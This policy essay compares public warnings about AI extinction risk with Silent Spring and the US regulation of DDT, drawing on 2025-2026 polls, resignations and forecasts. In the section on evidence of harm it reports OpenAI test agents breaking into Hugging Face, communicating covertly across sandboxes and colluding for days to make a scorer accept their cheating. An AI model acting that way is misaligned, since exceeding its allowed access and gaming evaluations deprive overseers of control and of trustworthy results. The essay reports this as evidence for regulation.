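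By this standard, the first political results of *Silent Spring* were mild. The book led to an inquiry, some hearings and the end of registration under protest, none of which was unthinkable or very burdensome. People who want AI companies to stop, or governments to sign a treaty on superintelligence, need a much larger change in opinion than Carson brought about in the two years after publication.

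### A bestseller and a documentary

By late 2025, prominent people had been warning about AI for years without much visible effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that the warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and suggested that talking to people directly about extinction may be a poor or even hopeless strategy. A writer for Waging Nonviolence (June 2025) thought people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" because the risks felt abstract or distant. Similarly, a technology founder argued in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that safety advocates open with the danger that moves people least, and that concrete, close harms would move them more.

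Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with extinction. They argue that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence and that success would kill everyone on Earth. They wrote for people who had never followed the subject. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, the book was an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it on their lists of the best books of 2025.

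The book also had respectable defenders lined up, as Carson's did. Its endorsers include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Stephen Fry and several former national security officials. One of those officials, the retired general Jack Shanahan, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but still thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. None of the printed endorsements mentions Carson, though the geneticist George Church comes closest by praising the book's account of the man who invented both leaded gasoline and Freon.

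In *Book Review*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, the reviewer thought the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". Clara Collier, who reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. Other readers were more impressed. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is subtitled "The scariest book of the year", and the reviewer thought the only question that mattered was whether the book was right.

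The complaints of Collier and the Transformer reviewer matter for the comparison because good prose was one of Carson's main advantages over earlier critics of DDT. But the book became a bestseller anyway, and good reviews from everyone might not have changed what happened next. In March 2026, six months after publication, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on from the fears of 2023 and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Its example of someone who had not moved on was Soares, the book's co-author.

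The documentary *The AI Doc* appeared that same month. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appears in the film, cited a different precedent for it: *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris said that seeing the danger clearly was the opposite of gloom, because it would let people choose something else. He wanted countries to agree on "clear red lines" against losing control of AI. He also wanted protection from misuse, mass surveillance and concentrated power, and help for people whose livelihoods AI threatens.

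Guest had also named *The Day After*, in 2023, as a film that may have contributed to the 1986 Reykjavik summit, though he said he hadn't checked the history. The film came out while the Nuclear Freeze movement was active, so Harris, who credits the film, and Lovely, who credits the movement, are drawing on the same period of nuclear fear. The effects of the two are at least as hard to separate as Carson's influence is from that of fallout and thalidomide. It was also easier for a film to find a mass audience in 1983, when most American viewers chose among three networks and a single broadcast could reach much of the country in one evening.

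### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest surge of attention so far followed a post on X by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response with reactions to earlier resignations.

| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views of the post |
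|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

The gap in views between Coxon and the others is too wide to dismiss, even though views are a crude measure. One person can account for several of them, and a view may last a second, whereas Carson's CBS audience had tuned in to an hour-long program. The reaction also went beyond X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international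 treaty.

Fame helps explain Carson's success, but it doesn't explain this. More senior people had already said much the same thing, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed. When Hinton quit, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were simply astonished by it. In February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centers, largely over electricity bills, and by September a warning about AI companies was reaching people who already distrusted them.

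Local resistance to data centers grew quickly. In November 2025 the literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who had just finished a history of Carson's era, complained on his blog ayjay (2025) that environmental writers said too much about "the planet" and too little about particular places, and that communities were putting up almost no coordinated resistance to data centers. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. If Lichtenberg is right, the critics of extinction talk were also partly right, because a warning about extinction spread only after a more immediate and concrete grievance had made people willing to listen.

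Another possible explanation for the surge is two events in July 2026, between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg mentions both events but attributes the surge mostly to data centers. The escape seems at least as likely to have mattered because, unlike electricity bills, it was a warning of the danger Coxon described. It is not possible to tell from one surge how much each contributed.

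Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can start by accident, depending on, for example, which accounts share a post first. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. Publicity wasn't evidence for Carson's claims either, and her case gained its authority when Kennedy's advisers examined the science and published their findings.

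### Warnings from inside the industry

Carson had never worked for a chemical company, and the chemical companies denied the danger she described. Many of the best-known warnings about AI, by contrast, come from people who built it. In May 2023, when Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger were all sounding alarms, The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* reported that AI researchers' concerns were drawing particular attention. In October 2026, the Winnipeg Free Press editorial *Time for AI guardrails is right now* likened AI to a genie and said people should worry because those who let it out "are now frantically warning us". Insiders know things that outsiders cannot, and Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's plans carried weight because he would know if a plan existed.

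Insiders who warn about AI also have a commercial interest in it. A company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and can then present itself as the responsible company to build it. The CounterPunch column *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic, and tells readers to be wary of any company that makes harmful software and wins praise for fixing the harm.

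In his endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Huw Price answers the objection that warnings about AI are marketing. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not from the AI industry and were warning about these risks before it existed in its present form. That answers the charge against them, but not against a chief executive who warns about AI while selling it. People who resign are in between. Coxon gave up his job and accused his own employer, which is hard to explain as marketing. For those who stay, one test is whether their company lobbies against regulation, because a company that does so while warning of catastrophe gives people good reason to doubt it. In remarks reported by Fortune, Hinton said the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and that the public would have to press governments to act.

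Sincere warnings about AI can also attract people to building it, whereas *Silent Spring* did not draw its readers into the DDT business. Yudkowsky began his career trying to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and turned to warnings when he realized how hard it would be to control. According to the Transformer review, his warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". The first person the reviewer mentions in this connection is a young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

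## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### Evidence of harm

Carson wrote about damage that had already happened. The grebes at Clear Lake were dead, and chemists could measure the DDD in the plankton, the fish and the birds. The gravest warnings about AI concern superintelligence, which nobody has built, so nobody can examine what it does.

Existing systems provide some evidence, and the best example is the July 2026 escape at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Without being told to, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research and reported in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)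 reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had put in separate test environments found an unauthorized way to communicate. Within four hours they discovered how to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

This is much weaker evidence for extinction than the dead grebes were for danger to birds. Carson's claim about birds required only that the same chemicals keep doing what they had already done. The extinction claim requires agents to become far more capable, to keep disregarding what their makers want, and to get past everything people do to stop them. Carson's argument about human health is a closer match, because she reasoned from animals to people, and it has held up only in part. Kennedy's advisers still thought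 that eliminating persistent pesticides should be the goal. A government panel has therefore been willing to recommend strong measures before the worst possibility was settled, though that panel also had plenty of evidence that pesticides were killing birds.

Evidence about AI is also harder for outsiders to get. Anyone could pick up a dead robin, and Carson built her case from journals and wildlife reports. Companies keep the records of what AI agents do on their own computers, and OpenAI decided which week of July counted as part of the Hugging Face incident. METR wants companies to log such incidents, investigate what caused the worst ones and let independent researchers do or review that work.

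### What a regulator could ban

The United States gave up DDT one use at a time, and farmers switched to other insecticides. AI is harder to restrict this way, because the same model may write software, tutor a child and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A regulator could forbid some of those uses, but that would not stop agents from breaking out during testing, before the product is sold.

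AI also benefits a wider range of people than DDT, which by 1972 mattered mainly to manufacturers and some growers. Americans are optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on its September poll. Many more people might therefore have to give something up if AI were limited.

However, limits on frontier AI need not take away the AI people already use. Carson wanted less spraying and better methods, and a rule on training more capable models could likewise leave today's models on sale. The public seems open to such limits. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent would not. Given four options on pace, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and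 another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

The requirement to register pesticides before sale seems a better model for AI than the cancellation of DDT, but it depends on good tests. Agents that cheat on a cybersecurity test might also cheat on a safety test, a problem that toxicology studies don't have because rats cannot work out that they are being tested.

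### One country acting alone

The EPA did not need other countries' agreement to cancel DDT's crop uses in 1972, and the order worked even though manufacturers could still export the chemical. Bald eagles recovered in the United States while India continued spraying. The treaty on DDT came into force 32 years after the American order, but the delay did little to reduce the order's benefits at home.

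A national law on AI would not protect people the way the pesticide laws did, because superintelligence built in one country could endanger everyone. Rivalry also makes governments reluctant to go first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. This rivalry is the strongest objection to using the pesticide laws as a model. DDT makers had foreign competitors too, but nobody thought the United States would be less secure if it sprayed less.

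The rivalry argument is weaker if American companies cannot keep their work secret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that if these companies soon train a system able to replace human AI researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the model itself. American companies would then be speeding up China's progress as well as their own. The group wants a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. An American law could impose the pause on American companies, and it would give American negotiators something to offer. It could not make China pause too, and each side would still need a way to check on the other.

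Voters seem less preoccupied than the president with the AI race against China. Slightly fewer than half of US adults call competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy, while about 8 in 10 say the same of keeping AI under human control.

### How much time there is

*Silent Spring* was published nearly ten years before the DDT order. If Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 was the equivalent of the book's publication, and events afterward took as long as they did in the 1960s and 1970s, the equivalent of the DDT order would come in 2036.

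| Result | Delay after *Silent Spring* | Same delay after Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| Science advisers report | about 8 months | May 2027 |
| First change in the law | 1 year 7 months | April 2028 |
| New agency opens | 8 years 2 months | November 2034 |
| DDT order | 9 years 8 months | May 2036 |

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that most of these dates would be too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once that happens, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

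These forecasts rely heavily on one METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extended several recent trends, most of which pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

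The group's dates have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. By November they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. This is a reason to distrust the exact dates, but the error was an underestimate. Other forecasters have also revised their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He adds that there are many skeptics.

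Governments can act faster than the table suggests. Nixon sent Congress his plan for the EPA in July 1970, and the agency opened that December. The starting date is also debatable. James Barrat published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, so anyone who treats it as the AI *Silent Spring* would have expected the equivalent of the DDT order by 2023. Counting from 2026 makes more sense because Barrat's book didn't alarm a large public. However, AI campaigners already have the kinds of arguments and organizations that Carson's readers had to build.

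Whether the harm can be reversed matters more than the exact dates. DDT was slow to break down, but eagles bred again once people used less of it, so even a late law was worth having. The same is true of many harms from AI, including computer break-ins, fraud and bad chatbot advice to children. For these, a Silent Spring moment could work in the usual way, with visible damage followed by rules. But nobody could pass a law after human extinction, and people might be unable to enforce one after losing control of superintelligence. Warnings about those dangers have to succeed before there is any such damage to point to.

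### What the polls of 2026 measured

Americans are worried about AI, as several polls found in different ways.

| Poll | Who was asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | How worried are you that AI might wipe out humanity? | 43% concerned |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? ("Not sure" allowed) | 63% too quickly |
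| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

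The table paraphrases all five questions. YouGov (2023) asked about "the end of the human race on Earth".

The wording explains some of the differences. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes people who are only somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and a person can be concerned about a danger without expecting it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked about likelihood and got a much lower figure. But Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each, so wording doesn't explain everything.

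Polls found surprisingly little change in the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly, even after the Hugging Face break-in and the surge that followed Coxon's post. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent in February, before both events. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent in a poll taken after them, from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The polls offered slightly different answer choices, so they can't rule out a modest rise, but most Americans evidently thought AI was moving too fast before either event.

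The public is therefore now generally aware of the danger, but few voters make it a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters expected it to cause extinction but left it off their list. Senators have little reason to act on that fear if people vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. Many voters also don't know whom to trust with the problem. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could do a good job of handling AI.

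### Extinction or jobs

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper that doubted extinction warnings, argues that they had not moved people to act because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It recommends starting with jobs and children instead.

Its main evidence is an October 2025 test with 1,063 people across the United States. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person random sets of four. In each set, people chose the messages that would motivate them most and least to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

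The test ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that a message about extinction has no effect, or that one about jobs gets anyone to sign anything. The focus groups gave some reason to doubt the jobs message, since people cared about losing their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. According to the paper, nobody has tested its psychological explanations on warnings about AI.

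The paper's strongest claim, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction, looks wrong after the events of 2026. Less than a year after the paper made it, a post about extinction had more than 100 million views. The paper's own reasoning may help explain this, because it made an exception for *The Day After*, whose viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. The Hugging Face break-in was a far smaller event, but it may have given people something real to connect with the idea of AI escaping control.

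Its practical advice has held up better. Distrust of data centers came before the surge, and it influenced how people voted. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that November. No comparable number of people has voted on extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Carson's readers may have been similar, if Lewis is right that poison in their own food alarmed them more than the loss of birds.

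It is unclear whether concern about jobs and children would produce laws that reduce the risk of extinction. The paper suggests it could, because required safety testing, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers could help with both kinds of risk. It cites environmental campaigns on separate problems, such as air quality and biodiversity, that eventually came together, but it describes this precedent as a guide and not a prediction. Politicians could just as easily set only an age limit for chatbots.

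### Whether to build a mass movement

AI safety advocates have mostly tried to persuade officials and companies directly. They got results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order and parts of the European Union's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order and the EU planned to weaken and delay its law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some advocates concluded they needed public pressure to protect such gains, while others thought public pressure would make things worse.

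Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, is the most prominent critic. He thinks that a popular movement would take up whatever draws a crowd, such as stopping data centers, and that the resulting laws would leave out extinction. The movement could also make AI safety groups lose their reputation for expertise. Some evidence already supports the second worry. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a man who had posted in an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack.

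Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whoever organizes voters will shape the result. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar case. It notes that a San Francisco protest in March against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most, while an industry-backed political fund had reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks talk of extinction will not draw large crowds, but concerns about jobs, surveillance and children might.

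The history of DDT supports parts of both arguments. The Environmental Defense Fund forced the DDT decision in court, using the kind of expertise Leicht wants to protect. But the agency it sued existed partly because millions of people were angry about smog and oil spills, and few of them had read the studies linking DDT to thin eggshells. A movement and a group of specialists can coexist if the specialists have some independent power, as the Fund did through the courts. AI safety groups don't yet have a comparable law to sue under.

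### The parties and Congress

Pesticide regulation had support from both parties. A Democratic president ordered the inquiry, and a Republican president created the EPA and, in 1972, signed a pesticide law passed by a Democratic Congress. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch fears that AI will instead divide the parties, as climate change later did.

Concern about AI seems to have begun to split along political lines. A study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, and in polling by YouGov (2026) before the summer, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said much the same in an AP-NORC poll. Those figures come from different pollsters, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*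 tracks worry about extinction over time. The share of liberals who worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

So far Republicans and Democrats differ much more in how worried they are than in what they want. Similar shares of both parties want the government to make human control of AI a priority, and most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast. The danger is that concern about AI becomes a way of opposing Trump, whose handling of AI 67 percent of adults dislike.

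In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside local ones, but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. The main AI safety bill was already before Congress in October, when Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would override some state laws.

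From January 2027 the United States will again have a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, as it did when the EPA opened. Nixon was also reluctant to regulate pollution, but he did not campaign against the idea. Trump has argued publicly against slowing AI down. If he vetoes an AI bill, its supporters will need two-thirds of each house to override him, which they cannot get without Republicans.
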